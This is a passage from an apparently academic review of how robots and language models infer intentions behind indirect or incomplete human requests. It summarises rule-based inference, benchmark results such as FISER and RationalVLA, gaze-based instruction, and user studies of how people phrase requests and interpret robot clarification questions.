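$$\text{says}(A, \text{needs}(C, D)) \;\wedge\; \text{believes}(A, \text{the robot is } A\text{'s subordinate}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{goal}(\text{the robot brings } D \text{ to } C) \quad [0.80,\ 0.90]$$

The first number in the brackets is how much evidence supports the conclusion, and the second is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them shows how much the robot doesn't know either way.

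Suppose a person tells the robot "I need a salad." The steps below use the paper's formulas and its numbers for a similar sentence, "Commander Z needs a medical kit":

1. The robot is fairly sure it heard the sentence correctly (0.95 to 1.00) and that this person regards it as a subordinate (0.80 to 0.90).
2. It multiplies the two lower numbers and the two upper ones, which gives 0.76 to 0.90 for the "if" part of the rule.
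3. It multiplies 0.76 by the rule's own lower number, 0.80, and keeps the rule's upper number. The interval for "this person wants me to bring a salad" is therefore 0.61 to 0.90.
4. It turns the interval $[a, b]$ into a certainty score, and asks a question if the score is below 0.1:

$$S = 1 + \frac{b}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{b}{\gamma} + \frac{1-a}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1-a}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + b - a$$

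Here the score is 0.115, so the robot fetches the salad. If the robot had been unsure how the person saw it (0.50 to 0.60), the interval would have been 0.38 to 0.90 and the score 0.02, so the robot would have asked.

The rule depends on what the speaker believes, so the same words can mean different things from different people. Under another of the eight rules, a speaker who thinks they are the robot's subordinate wants to know where to find the thing. In the medical-kit demonstration, a robot that couldn't tell which rule applied asked whether the speaker wanted directions or wanted it to bring a kit. It composed the question by running the same rules backwards, from intention to words.

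The score is 0 both when the evidence is evenly balanced and when there is none, so the robot asks in either case. When the two ends of the interval are equal, the cutoff means the robot asks whenever the probability is between 0.32 and 0.68. The cutoff doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be, although it should be stricter for a medical kit than for a salad.

Rules fail when the phrasing is unfamiliar. If the person says "I haven't eaten since breakfast", no rule matches and the algorithm returns no intentions. Williams and colleagues left such requests to future work, planning to add reasoning about the speaker's plans. A rule can also match too easily. "I need a holiday" fits the pattern, and because the rule puts no condition on $D$, it would give the robot the goal of bringing the person a holiday. An engineer has to add a condition or another rule for each such exception.

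Williams and colleagues say that their robot run is a demonstration, not an evaluation. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) later reported that their mechanisms could handle every indirect request in their experiments. This suggests that a rule table can cover the phrasings people use in a limited task, but it doesn't show how often the rules misfire on ordinary statements. Deciding when a phrase carries an indirect meaning may take more than pattern matching. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* formalizes what the speaker must believe and intend for a phrase to have that meaning.

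### Naming the intention before acting

A large language model needs no rule table. Its training text contains many examples of people mentioning what they lack and others fetching it, so it can probably understand "I haven't eaten since breakfast" as a request for food. But the inference happens inside the network, where the designer can't easily see it.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, tested whether a model follows instructions better when it has to state the person's intention first. Their framework, FISER ("Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning"), splits the task into working out what the person wants the robot to do and then planning how to do it.

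They used HandMeThat, a text-only household benchmark. A simulated person works towards a hidden goal, for example by putting several books into a box, and then says something like "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot gets one attempt of four or five steps, since with unlimited tries it could hand over objects until one was right.

The tasks have four levels. At Level 1, the instruction is clear. At Level 2, the robot also needs to infer the person's goal from their actions. Level 3 adds the kind of reasoning that RSA describes. If the only coat is on the sofa and there are books all over the room, "from the sofa" points to a book, because a person who wanted the coat could have asked for it. At Level 4, the instruction is still ambiguous, and the robot can only guess from what people usually want.

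The FISER network has about five million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its first layers predict the robot's task, such as handing over a particular book. This prediction then replaces the instruction as input to the last layers, which choose the actions. One version first predicts the part of the person's plan that the request serves, in a fixed form such as "all books inside a box".

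| Success rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt with task knowledge | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, states the robot's task first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Trained network, straight to actions | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Trained network, states the robot's task first | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| Trained network, states the person's plan and then the task | 72% | 74% | 52% | 51% |

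Stating the task first raised the trained network's average from 52% to 64.5% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 32% to 38%. Stating the person's plan as well helped the network only at Level 4 and hurt it at Level 1, where the instruction is already complete.

The trained network's gain may not come only from reasoning in steps, because to learn the intermediate step it also received the correct task for every training example, which the network that went straight to actions did not. The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the two stages together instead of separately, the network did slightly worse at Level 1 than one with no intermediate step (74% against 78%), though it kept its gain at Level 2.

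The network also beat people at Levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned which goals the simulator tends to generate. GPT-4 Turbo had no such training, and some of its errors look reasonable. It once fetched a radish for someone making soup, which counted as wrong because the benchmark's goals don't include radishes in soup. So the gap between the two models partly reflects familiarity with the benchmark.

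Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, repeated the prompting method with newer models. GPT-5 succeeded 81%, 18%, 8% and 7% of the time on the four levels. These rates are lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 results at every level except the first, but the episodes and worked examples were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model is worse. From Level 1 to Level 2, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell by 44 percentage points and GPT-5's by 63.

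Their alternative, CEMIR, drops FISER's explicit stages and adds a generated description and picture of each of the person's actions. With GPT-5 it scored 83%, 18%, 7% and 8%, and the two methods did not differ significantly for any of the four models at any level. Prompting a model to name the intention therefore had no measurable advantage over giving it generated descriptions and pictures. The study had no condition with neither, so it can't show whether both helped or neither did. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.

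### Instructions that fit nothing in view

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which map camera images and words directly to movements. Their designers usually assume that every instruction can be carried out. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption with a dataset of over 14,000 defective instructions. Each one names a colour, shape or object that isn't there, requires a movement the arm can't make, is unsafe, or is unrelated to the scene.

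In one test, the instruction mentioned an orange block, but there was none on the table. RoboFlamingo, a fine-tuned model, picked up the red block and put it in a cabinet. The next instruction was to lift the red block from the table, and the robot failed that as well.

RationalVLA combines a language model that also processes images of the scene with a separate movement policy. For each instruction, the language model outputs either a marker that carries a summary of the task to the movement policy or one that stops the robot. In simulated sequences of five paraphrased tasks that began with a defective instruction, RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 tasks in a row. A similar movement policy with GPT-4o screening its instructions averaged 1.30.

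Most of that lead comes from following unusual wording, such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon, rather than from refusing defective instructions. On the same kind of paraphrased tasks without a defective instruction, RationalVLA completed an average of 2.48 and the GPT-4o system 1.42, so RationalVLA was already about one task ahead. Adding the defective instruction reduced the GPT-4o system's average by only 0.12 tasks, so GPT-4o was good at screening out such instructions. On a real arm, RationalVLA completed 80% of 60 two-part trials that began with a defective instruction, and the GPT-4o system completed 8%.

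Refusing is safer than moving the wrong block, but a person who asks for an orange block may be looking at the red one. RSA with a small allowance for wrong words would give the red block some probability, and the robot could ask whether the person meant that one. RationalVLA's training data pairs every such mismatch with a refusal, so nothing in that data would teach it that the speaker may have chosen the wrong word.

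### Where the person is looking

People also leave out words because they are looking at or pointing to what they mean. In *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people wear smart glasses that record their speech, their view and the point they are looking at. Every so often, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite processes the latest stretch of this video. For each request, it writes a detailed instruction and selects the frame in which the person's gaze or gesture best shows the target. A vision-language-action model then carries out the instruction using that frame.

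In one task, a person points at three of six muffins and says "Give me this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin". In the others, they ask the robot to sort tumblers into baskets or pass tools while they assemble a stand. Four people ran 48 trials per task. EDITH fulfilled every request in 48.6% of trials and 75.9% of individual requests, while systems that used only the words completed fewer than 7% of trials. The task design largely explains that gap, because the words alone were never enough. In a more informative comparison, a words-only robot received complete instructions, such as the flavour of each muffin, and still succeeded only 38.9% of the time.

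One baseline used a fixed rule to pick the video frame, choosing the moment when the person's gaze rested on something as they said "this" or "there". Lee and colleagues gave it the same movement model as EDITH. It did better than the other baselines but worse than EDITH, because people's eyes move ahead of their speech. By the time someone says "this muffin", they may be looking at the next one. When the person kept glancing at a phone between requests, the baseline's success rate on the muffin task fell from 22.9% to 12.5%, while EDITH's did not fall.

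Putting the intention into words also loses information. When Lee and colleagues passed on only the written instruction, without the frame, success on the muffin task fell by 41.7 points. Gemini often described the wrong muffin, and sometimes it described the right one in words that were not in the movement model's training data.

### Letting people edit their own instructions

All of these systems try to recover what a person left out. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, point out that people who give robots step-by-step instructions tend to specify too much. A nurse might tell a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will still go to room 1201 before turning back.

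A listener that treats every word as chosen for a reason would make this worse by assuming that the nurse cares about the room. Distill instead gets this information from the user, who describes the task in ordinary language and then as a list of steps. The program removes steps that later ones imply, such as walking to a doctor before delivering something to them, and the user can restore any of them. The user then says whether they care about each remaining action itself or only its result, and which steps must happen in order.

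Li and Porfirio report that the method helped people in a crowdsourced study express and refine what they wanted. It takes more effort than saying a single sentence, so it suits a delivery round planned in advance better than a request for a fork. It also leaves the robot less to infer, whichever kind of inference it uses.

### Explicit and implicit inference compared

| | Bayesian model of the speaker | Rules | Neural network |
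|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Possible goals, action costs and the steps worth mentioning | Each phrasing, its context and two numbers | A prompt, or many labelled examples |
| Uncertainty | A probability for every listed goal | An interval for every intention the rules produce | Often none, unless designers extract and calibrate it |
| What limits scaling | The number of goals and possible commands | The number of phrasings and exceptions | How far a new home differs from the training data |
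| Tracing an error | Check each likelihood | Find the rule that fired | Inspect an intermediate step, or swap a component and rerun |

The first row is inferred from how the systems work; I found no study that measured the labour. With networks, much of the manual work goes into preparing data. For EDITH, researchers recorded 80 to 120 demonstrations per task and split each one into labelled steps. FISER's network needed the correct intention for every training example, which is available in a simulator but not in a real household.

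Most of the evidence on uncertainty covers one approach at a time, and I found no test of all three approaches' confidence on the same requests. Ren and colleagues' KnowNo had to calibrate a language model's probabilities on scenarios with known answers. FISER's network gives every object a score, and Wan and colleagues report how often the top-scoring object was correct (82% at Level 2, 68% at Level 4), which doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated. Williams and colleagues' intervals started from numbers they chose by hand. Even a readable confidence doesn't help if the robot ignores it, as GPT 5.1 seemed to do with an unreliable speaker.

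The closest thing to a direct test of scaling is Wan and colleagues' comparison of their network with Cao and colleagues' system, which infers goals step by step using hand-written logical structures. On an older version of HandMeThat, the network succeeded on 90%, 63%, 28% and 41% of tasks at Levels 1 to 4, and the hand-built system on 28%, 25%, 21% and 22%. But the hand-built system also failed most Level 1 tasks, which have no hidden meaning to infer, so much of its trouble must have other causes. Language models did poorly in crowded scenes. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate stayed below 85% even when researchers removed every irrelevant object, and it dropped steeply as they put the objects back.

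I found no direct test of an explicit Bayesian model against a current language model. The comparison of CLIPS with GPT-4V is out of date, and Saad and colleagues' results for newer models aren't comparable with those of CLIPS. I also found no test of rules against a language model on the same indirect requests. The closest is EDITH's comparison of Gemini with the gaze rule, in which Gemini did better.

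The evidence on tracing errors is better. Because FISER's steps are separate, Wan and colleagues could sort failures into wrong intentions, redundant actions (such as handing over a book that was already in the box) and bad plans. They found bad plans in about 20% of GPT-4 Turbo's Level 2 attempts, which matches its failure rate at Level 1. Lee and colleagues replaced Gemini with a person who supplied the correct instructions and frames. The improvement showed how much Gemini's mistakes had reduced performance, and the remaining failures came from the movement model. On average, Gemini accounted for the larger share of the failures, mostly by choosing a frame slightly before or after the right moment. An engineer can find and rewrite a faulty rule, but Lee and colleagues propose more training to fix Gemini's errors.

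## How people phrase requests to robots

Speaker models and rule tables are useful to robots mainly because people don't always give plain, complete commands. Researchers have studied what people say to robots mainly through Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden operator controls the robot. The operator can make the robot appear to understand everything, or misunderstand in exactly the way the experimenters want.

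### How often people ask indirectly

Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, had 49 people give orders to a small wheeled robot while an operator in a nearby room drove it and chose its replies. Some participants ordered three courses from the robot as a waiter. The others told it to knock down three towers of cans, a task with no customary form of request. In each setting, about half the participants had a robot that carried out indirect requests such as "Could you knock down the red tower?" The rest had one that acted only on direct commands ("Bring me a salad") and bare names ("salad"). This second robot answered "Could you...?" with "Yes, I am able to do that" and "I'd like..." with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact", then asked for the order again.

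Of the 295 utterances about the task, 52% were indirect, and 69% of participants made at least one indirect request. On average, 75% of a participant's utterances were indirect in the restaurant setting, compared with 16% in the towers setting.

Participants seem to have avoided direct commands for reasons other than rudeness. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated how appropriate various phrasings would have been. "Could I get...?" scored a median of 9.5 out of 10 in the restaurant and 1 at the towers, while direct commands scored 10 overall, with no significant difference between the settings. Restaurant customers mostly used other phrasings even though they considered commands perfectly acceptable. Williams and colleagues suggest that in familiar settings people may choose a phrasing more because it is customary than because they expect it to work.

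The pragmatic speaker in RSA does not account for custom. A modeller could add it through the cost term, by assigning "Could I get a salad?" a lower cost than "Bring me a salad" in a restaurant. Otherwise, a listener that reasons about why the customer avoided the plain command may infer a difference in meaning when the customer was only following custom.

Williams and colleagues found that, on average, 46% of participants' utterances were indirect, and they conclude that a robot that can't handle indirect requests could misunderstand that share of what people say. They compare this with speech recognition, where getting 6.9% of words wrong was still considered too many. However, the 46% is a share of utterances, while the 6.9% is a share of words. If word errors are independent, a 6.9% rate means that about half of all ten-word sentences contain an error. The 46% is also an average over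 two settings, and a real robot would probably work in a setting closer to one of them.

Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, also report that people tend to give robots indirect instructions, especially in settings with established conventions. Their article includes a preliminary analysis of the restaurant data from the same experiment, so it is not independent support.

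People might speak this way to anyone, or they might be blunter with machines. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues asked 33 people to arrange a miniature room however they liked, then to teach a person and a humanoid robot to copy the arrangement at full size. A human operated the robot every time. The researchers told some participants this and told the others that the robot was autonomous. The table shows how many people made at least one indirect request, calculated from the reported percentages.

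| What participants believed about the robot | Indirect with the person | Indirect with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (17 people) | 12 | 5 |
| Human-operated (16 people) | 8 | 9 |

The overall share of indirect instructions did not differ significantly between the human and the robot, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that people use politeness strategies equally often with both. With only 33 participants, the study cannot establish that. The pattern in the table narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053) and suggests that people may be more direct with a robot they believe to be autonomous. Later papers overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that people are as indirect with robots as with one another.

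### What a literal robot costs

Filling three orders took a median of four utterances with the robot that understood indirect requests and six with the literal one. Some people needed far more than six with the literal robot, and its standard deviation was 7.4 utterances, compared with 1.2 for the robot that understood indirect requests.

One customer asked the robot waiter, "Can I have one water?" and it replied, "Yes, that is permissible." When the customer said, "I'll take one water", the robot thanked them for sharing an "interesting prediction". After ten failed requests, the customer said, "My order is water", and the robot went to fetch it. The customer then used the same phrasing to order the other two courses.

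The difference between four and six utterances reflects both the robot's literal interpretation and its replies, which gave the customer no clue that the phrasing was the problem. A robot that couldn't tell a question from a request could have asked "Shall I bring it?", which would have added one turn, but neither version of the robot did this.

People also rated the literal robot lower. Its median scores were 8 out of 10 for being easy to interact with and 7 for comprehension, while the other robot scored 10 on both. But Williams and colleagues note that people viewed both robots positively on every question.

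In *Can you pass that tool?*, Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) studied the same contrast in physical teamwork. Each of 36 people did three tasks with a robot that had a head and an arm: building a structure from foam bricks, sorting cubes, and sanding a block that the robot held and turned. The robot started without knowing the goal, so the person had to explain it. One operator moved the arm from behind a one-way mirror. A second sat beside the robot, supposedly to press the emergency button, and chose what the robot said.

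Half the participants had a robot that understood indirect requests, and half had one that understood only literal requests. The literal robot was stricter than the waiter in the restaurant study, who accepted a bare "salad". When a person wanted the block turned to its final side and said "And the last one", the robot did not answer or move. Zhang and colleagues count such fragments as indirect speech, so more kinds of misunderstanding count against a robot in their study than in the restaurant study.

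After each task, participants rated the team and the robot. The robot that understood indirect requests scored higher on all four measures. To show the size of the effects, the table gives the chance that a participant would rate this robot above a given point on the scale, if they had a 50% chance of rating the literal robot above the same point. The figures are converted from the published estimates, assuming the standard logistic form of the statistical model.

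| What people rated | Chance with the understanding robot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How fluently the team worked | 72% | 54–85% |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 75% | 53–89% |
| Sense of working towards the same goal | 91% | 74–97% |
| How human-like the robot seemed | 94% | 80–98% |

The two largest effects are perhaps the least surprising, since the literal robot responded to "The blue block needs to..." by thanking the person for the information and staying still. The effects on fluency and trust probably matter more for deciding whether to build such a robot, but their intervals extend almost to 50%, which would mean no effect.

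All four measures are opinions. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse how long the tasks took or how many mistakes the teams made, although their abstract reports better "team performance". *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, a shorter summary of the same experiment by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, describes the benefit as improved "task efficiency" but reports only the same questionnaire scores. The count of utterances in the restaurant study is better evidence that robots waste people's time when they take requests literally.

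The estimates are also optimistic because hidden human operators interpreted the indirect requests for the robot that could respond to them, so the study compares near-perfect understanding with none. A real system would sometimes act on a remark that wasn't a request, and participants worried that such mistakes could lead to mistrust. The sample may also have been unusually receptive, since most participants were university students and the researchers had screened out people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots.

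A literal robot of this kind is also a weak baseline by now. Several participants expected a recent language model to handle at least "Can you...?", and even a short list of rules would cover most of the phrasings the waiter failed on. Requests such as "And the last one" are harder because they depend on what has just happened. Participants tended to use them when they were confident that the robot shared their understanding of the task.

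### Whether people change how they speak

Williams and colleagues write in their abstract that people commonly use indirect requests even with robots that have shown they cannot understand them. In the discussion, however, they write that their results do not support the hypothesis that people prefer to keep making such requests to these robots.

The figures allow both readings. The median participant phrased 40% of their utterances indirectly with the literal robot, compared with 100% with the robot that understood indirect requests. A share calculated over the whole session can't distinguish a person who won't adapt from one who adapts after two attempts, because someone who tries two indirect requests, finds a form that works and uses it for all three orders also reaches 40%. The customer who wanted water took much longer to adapt. Williams and colleagues suspect that people might not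 have tried indirect requests at all if someone had told them at the start that only direct ones would work.

When asked what they would do differently next time, 34 of the 49 participants said they would change their phrasing. Seven clearly meant they would be more direct, and all seven had used the literal robot. One wrote, "I would speak to the robot very literally, not like a human." Another six wanted to be less direct, mostly out of curiosity about what the robot would do.

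People may also persist with indirect requests because they think the robot has misheard them. Zhang and colleagues often observed this among participants with the literal robot, who repeated the same request slowly, word by word. Once participants worked out the real problem, they used direct commands more consistently, with occasional lapses. Some compared rephrasing a request to writing a prompt for a chatbot, and found it harder to do aloud in front of a physical robot. Several thought rephrasing would take less effort with practice, but one still preferred indirect requests after learning that they didn't work. The interviewers had described the other version of the robot to each participant before asking these questions, which may have influenced the answers.

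People also bring habits from other machines. One man mostly gave direct commands to the robot that understood indirect ones, because his experience with language models had made him doubt that it would understand them. Habits from instructing robots can also carry over to instructing people. In the room-arranging study, one participant told the robot's operator to "Go forward point-two-five seconds", then asked a human standing in front of him to move a box towards the wall for "point-two seconds".

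If the people in a set of recordings had learned to talk to a robot that interprets them literally, a speaker model trained on their commands will predict direct phrasing, and it may over-interpret an ordinary "Could you...?" from someone who has never used a robot. Sessions of three orders or three tasks are too short to show what phrasing people settle on after months with the same robot.

Participants sometimes preferred direct commands, most often for clarity. Two interviewees said that high-risk work called for commands that nobody could misread, while complex but low-risk work benefited from natural conversation. The experiment did not test this because it used only low-risk objects such as foam bricks and sandpaper. Preferring clear commands for risky work does fit the payoff rule for asking questions, since a clear command can make a robot confident enough to take a risky action without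 asking. But people under pressure may still phrase requests loosely out of habit, so a robot doing dangerous work would still need to check what they meant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot with limited understanding could say so at the start by asking for "clear, precise, direct instructions". Neither they nor Williams and colleagues tested whether people would then comply.

### How much people spell out

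Even a direct request can leave out information a robot needs. For example, "Put the fruit in the bowl" doesn't specify which objects are fruit or that the job takes three trips.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. They broke each task into steps, each with an action, an object and a destination. If there are three pieces of fruit, "Put the fruit in the bowl" expresses three steps as one and mentions all nine components. It names six of them directly, the actions and destinations, but the hearer has to look to see which objects are meant.

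| Average instruction | One-step tasks | Tasks with three or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Components mentioned in any form | 95% | 74% |
| Components named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separate expressions per step | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People shorten their requests for some long tasks more than for others. They state a rule or the overall aim when the objects have something in common, and list more of the steps when the steps are unrelated.

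Xu and Wu then measured how much this kind of shortening hurts a robot's performance. They gave three robot models different versions of the same instructions for 120 simulated tasks. The figures below are for π0.5, the vision-language-action model that did best.

| Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| Describes objects and places, so the robot has to look for them | 35.2% |
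| States the result ("The banana should be in the bowl") | 33.5% |
| Leaves out the objects and destinations | 26.9% |
| States only an intention ("I want to clear the table") | 22.8% |

The model's performance dropped only a little when it could find the answer by looking, and much more when it had to infer what the person wanted. Combining steps in one collective phrase also reduced success, from 23.5% to 13.1% on the 50 tasks where such a phrase could cover several objects. Even complete instructions worked better when given one step at a time, which raised the weakest model's success from 8.2% to 19.5%. So people are least explicit about steps in long tasks, where these models depend most on explicit steps.

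The mismatch may be smaller in practice, because the participants were writing for another person and the studies above suggest that people become more explicit with a robot that fails. The robots were also tested on generated instructions modelled on the participants' sentences, so the success rates don't show how well a robot would follow what the 50 people wrote.

People writing for a robot can include too many steps. *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) reports a crowdsourced study that asked people to describe tasks to an imagined robot and then list the steps. The lists consistently contained redundant steps of the kind that the paper's Distill program removes. People writing one sentence for a human instead leave out most of the steps. The format probably accounts for some of that difference, and neither study varied the format and the listener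 separately.

The descriptions also left gaps that the lists did not fill. People rarely used words like "if" or "when", so a robot would have to work out what to do if something it needed was missing. Whether people mentioned order depended on how the assignment was worded. When they had a set of goals to pass on, 76.7% of the descriptions contained words such as "then" or "next", but only 22.6% did when people described a task of their own. Li and Porfirio caution that these findings are preliminary. If they hold for speech, a robot should not assume that a person wants things done in the order they mention them.

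## What people expect a robot to fill in

When people leave something out of a request, they usually have some idea of how the robot should fill the gap. Someone who says "Go forward three metres" without mentioning the chair two metres ahead would still be surprised if the robot drove into it.

Moolchandani, Hayes and Marge (2018), in *Evaluating Robot Behavior in Response to Natural Language*, had 21 volunteers judge how a virtual robot carried out eight navigation instructions from a corpus of human-robot dialogue. The robot's movements matched the volunteers' expectations better when the robot showed awareness of its surroundings and when it seemed to look after its own safety.

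A speaker model wouldn't help the robot much here. A person who wants it to avoid the chair and a person who doesn't care would both say "go forward three metres", because people rarely mention the chair. The robot has to get the preference from somewhere else, such as its prior or the costs it assigns to its own actions.

This was a two-page paper with initial findings, and 21 judges are too few to show how people weigh the robot's safety against the words of an instruction when the two conflict. There is somewhat better evidence that people expect more than literal obedience. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' key puzzles, raters' choices of how the robot should help were much closer to those of an assistant that inferred the person's goal than to those of assistants that took instructions literally.

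### When a question sounds like consent

People also expect a robot to have a reason for asking a question. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student", there are two students in the room, and the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" The question suggests that the robot would punch one of them. If the person answers "Alice" and the robot refuses, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

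*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) explains the inference in this example with Grice's maxims. A cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and needed. If the robot would refuse either way, it doesn't need to know which student the person means. The payoff rule for asking gives the same result, since a question has no value if no answer could change what the robot does.

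The robot may have firm rules against hurting people. But robots that can ask for clarification typically do so as soon as a phrase fits more than one person or object, before they check whether the action is allowed. An onlooker who doesn't know this has the wrong speaker model for the robot. Suppose the onlooker starts with a 10% estimate that the robot is willing to hit someone, and thinks a willing robot would ask "Alice or Bob?" 90% of the time and an unwilling one only 10% of the time. Hearing the question then raises the estimate to 50%. If the robot would ask regardless of its willingness, the estimate should have stayed at 10%.

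In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested whether people draw this inference. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 58. Participants watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, said that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on a computer. They then rated, from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was.

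Half of the participants next saw a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both videos, the robot asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

Before the second video, people thought that knocking over a computer was wrong (the average rating was probably between 1.8 and 2.6) and that the robot would mostly agree (2.4 to 3.4). Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the "knock over" exchange than in the group that saw "inspect" (95% intervals from about 0.5 to 1.6). If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the average person in the "knock over" group shifted more than about 85% of the "inspect" group. Earlier experiments in which people only read such dialogues gave similar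 results.

The rise in the first rating is more worrying because it suggests that the exchange changed people's view of the action as well as their view of the robot. However, the two videos differed in the person's request as well as in the robot's question. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request alone might have caused the shift, or that people may have got used to the idea of knocking over a computer. They also don't know what participants concluded, since someone might have decided that damaging equipment is acceptable or only that these computers weren't important.

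### Checking each reading before asking

The remedy in the 2022 paper is to check every reading before saying anything:

1. The robot lists the readings that the words leave open. For "get the vase", these might be a plastic vase and a fragile one.
2. It simulates carrying out each reading in a copy of its own knowledge of the world, and rejects any that would break a rule or that it couldn't complete.
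3. If several readings survive, it asks about those only. If one survives, it says that it assumes the person meant that one and starts. If none survives, it explains why it can't do any of them.

If the robot has a rule against touching the fragile vase, it says it will get the plastic one and fetches it, even though the person's words fit both vases equally well. Asking which vase the person meant is less useful than usual, because the robot won't bring the fragile one whatever the answer.

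Suppose, as before, that a right result earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, a question loses 5 and doing nothing earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the person meant the plastic vase. Fetching it earns $20p - 10$ on average. Asking earns 5 points if they meant that vase and loses 5 if they didn't, which averages $10p - 5$. Fetching is therefore better whenever $p$ is above 0.5, compared with the usual threshold of 0.75. Jackson and Williams expect people acting in good faith to mean the permitted object, which would put $p$ above 0.5. If a wrong result loses 90 points, the threshold rises to 0.94, and they too suggest that the robot should wait for confirmation when a wrong assumption could do serious damage.

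The robot's list of objects can also be incomplete. If the person meant a third vase that it can't see, the robot will bring the wrong one.

To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video of someone alone in an office who tells Pepper to steal "the cash box" as a bonus. Half saw Pepper ask whether the person meant the green box or the red one. The other half saw it give the new method's reply, that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The table gives a Bayes factor for each question, which is how many times more probable the answers are if the new reply made the predicted difference than if it made none.

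| What people rated | Direction with the new reply | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent the robot seemed | Higher | 798 |
| How appropriate its reply was | Higher | 7,691 |
| Whether the robot would think the theft permissible | Lower | 12,924 |
| Whether they themselves thought it permissible | Lower | 19 |

These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. The evidence is weakest for people's own moral view, though a factor of 19 is still fairly strong.

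The person's request was the same in both videos, so the request alone can't explain these differences, as it might have in 2019. But participants gave no ratings before the video, and no group saw the request without a reply, so the robot's question may have made the theft seem more acceptable, or its refusal may have made it seem less so. The first video also stopped before the robot would have refused. Jackson and Williams think showing the refusal might narrow the gap but wouldn't close it. I expect the gap in beliefs about the robot would narrow most, since a refusal is direct evidence about what the robot will do.

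Participants in both experiments watched videos of someone else giving an order to a real robot. They gave their opinions straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or changes how people behave.

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, found that people expect a robot to adjust how politely it refuses, but not to copy human manners exactly. People found direct, formal wording more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal wording. How indirectly people speak to robots is therefore a poor guide to how they want robots to refuse them.

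### Whose left?

How capable people think a machine is also affects what they leave it to work out. Loy and Demberg (2023) studied this in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, using instructions such as "Give me the stapler on the right". Two identical staplers lay on a virtual table, and the partner giving the instruction sometimes sat opposite the participant. The participant could pick the stapler on their own right, assuming that the partner had allowed for their viewpoint, or take the partner's viewpoint and pick the one on the partner's right.

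In the first two experiments, the partner was supposedly either another person or a computer program. In the third it was always a computer, with either an old-fashioned start-up window and a crude synthetic voice or a modern look and sound. The table shows how many people used their own viewpoint in more than 70% of the trials where the partner sat opposite.

| Instructions | Partner | Mostly used their own viewpoint |
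|---|---|---|
| Left and right (274 people) | Human | 81% |
| | Computer | 89% |
| Front and back (220 people) | Human | 8% |
| | Computer | 31% |
| Both kinds (284 people) | Basic computer | 38% |
| | Modern computer | 60% |

Loy and Demberg conclude that people leave more of the work to a partner they consider capable. Nearly everyone in the first experiment used their own viewpoint, perhaps because many people find it hard to judge left and right from someone else's.

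The third experiment is the most convincing because it dropped only 18 people, all for apparently confusing front and back. The first two dropped 175 and 114 people who doubted that their partner or the interaction was genuine, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting. The third experiment's weakness is that the modern voice was also slightly easier to understand, so looks, voice and clarity all changed together.

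Loy and Demberg modelled their experiment on one from 2011 that had the opposite result, with more people adopting their partner's viewpoint when they thought the partner was a computer. In a 2006 study they cite, people directing a robot sometimes got up from their chairs to match its viewpoint. Loy and Demberg suggest that people have come to expect more of machines since then. The reversal fits that explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the mix of instructions.

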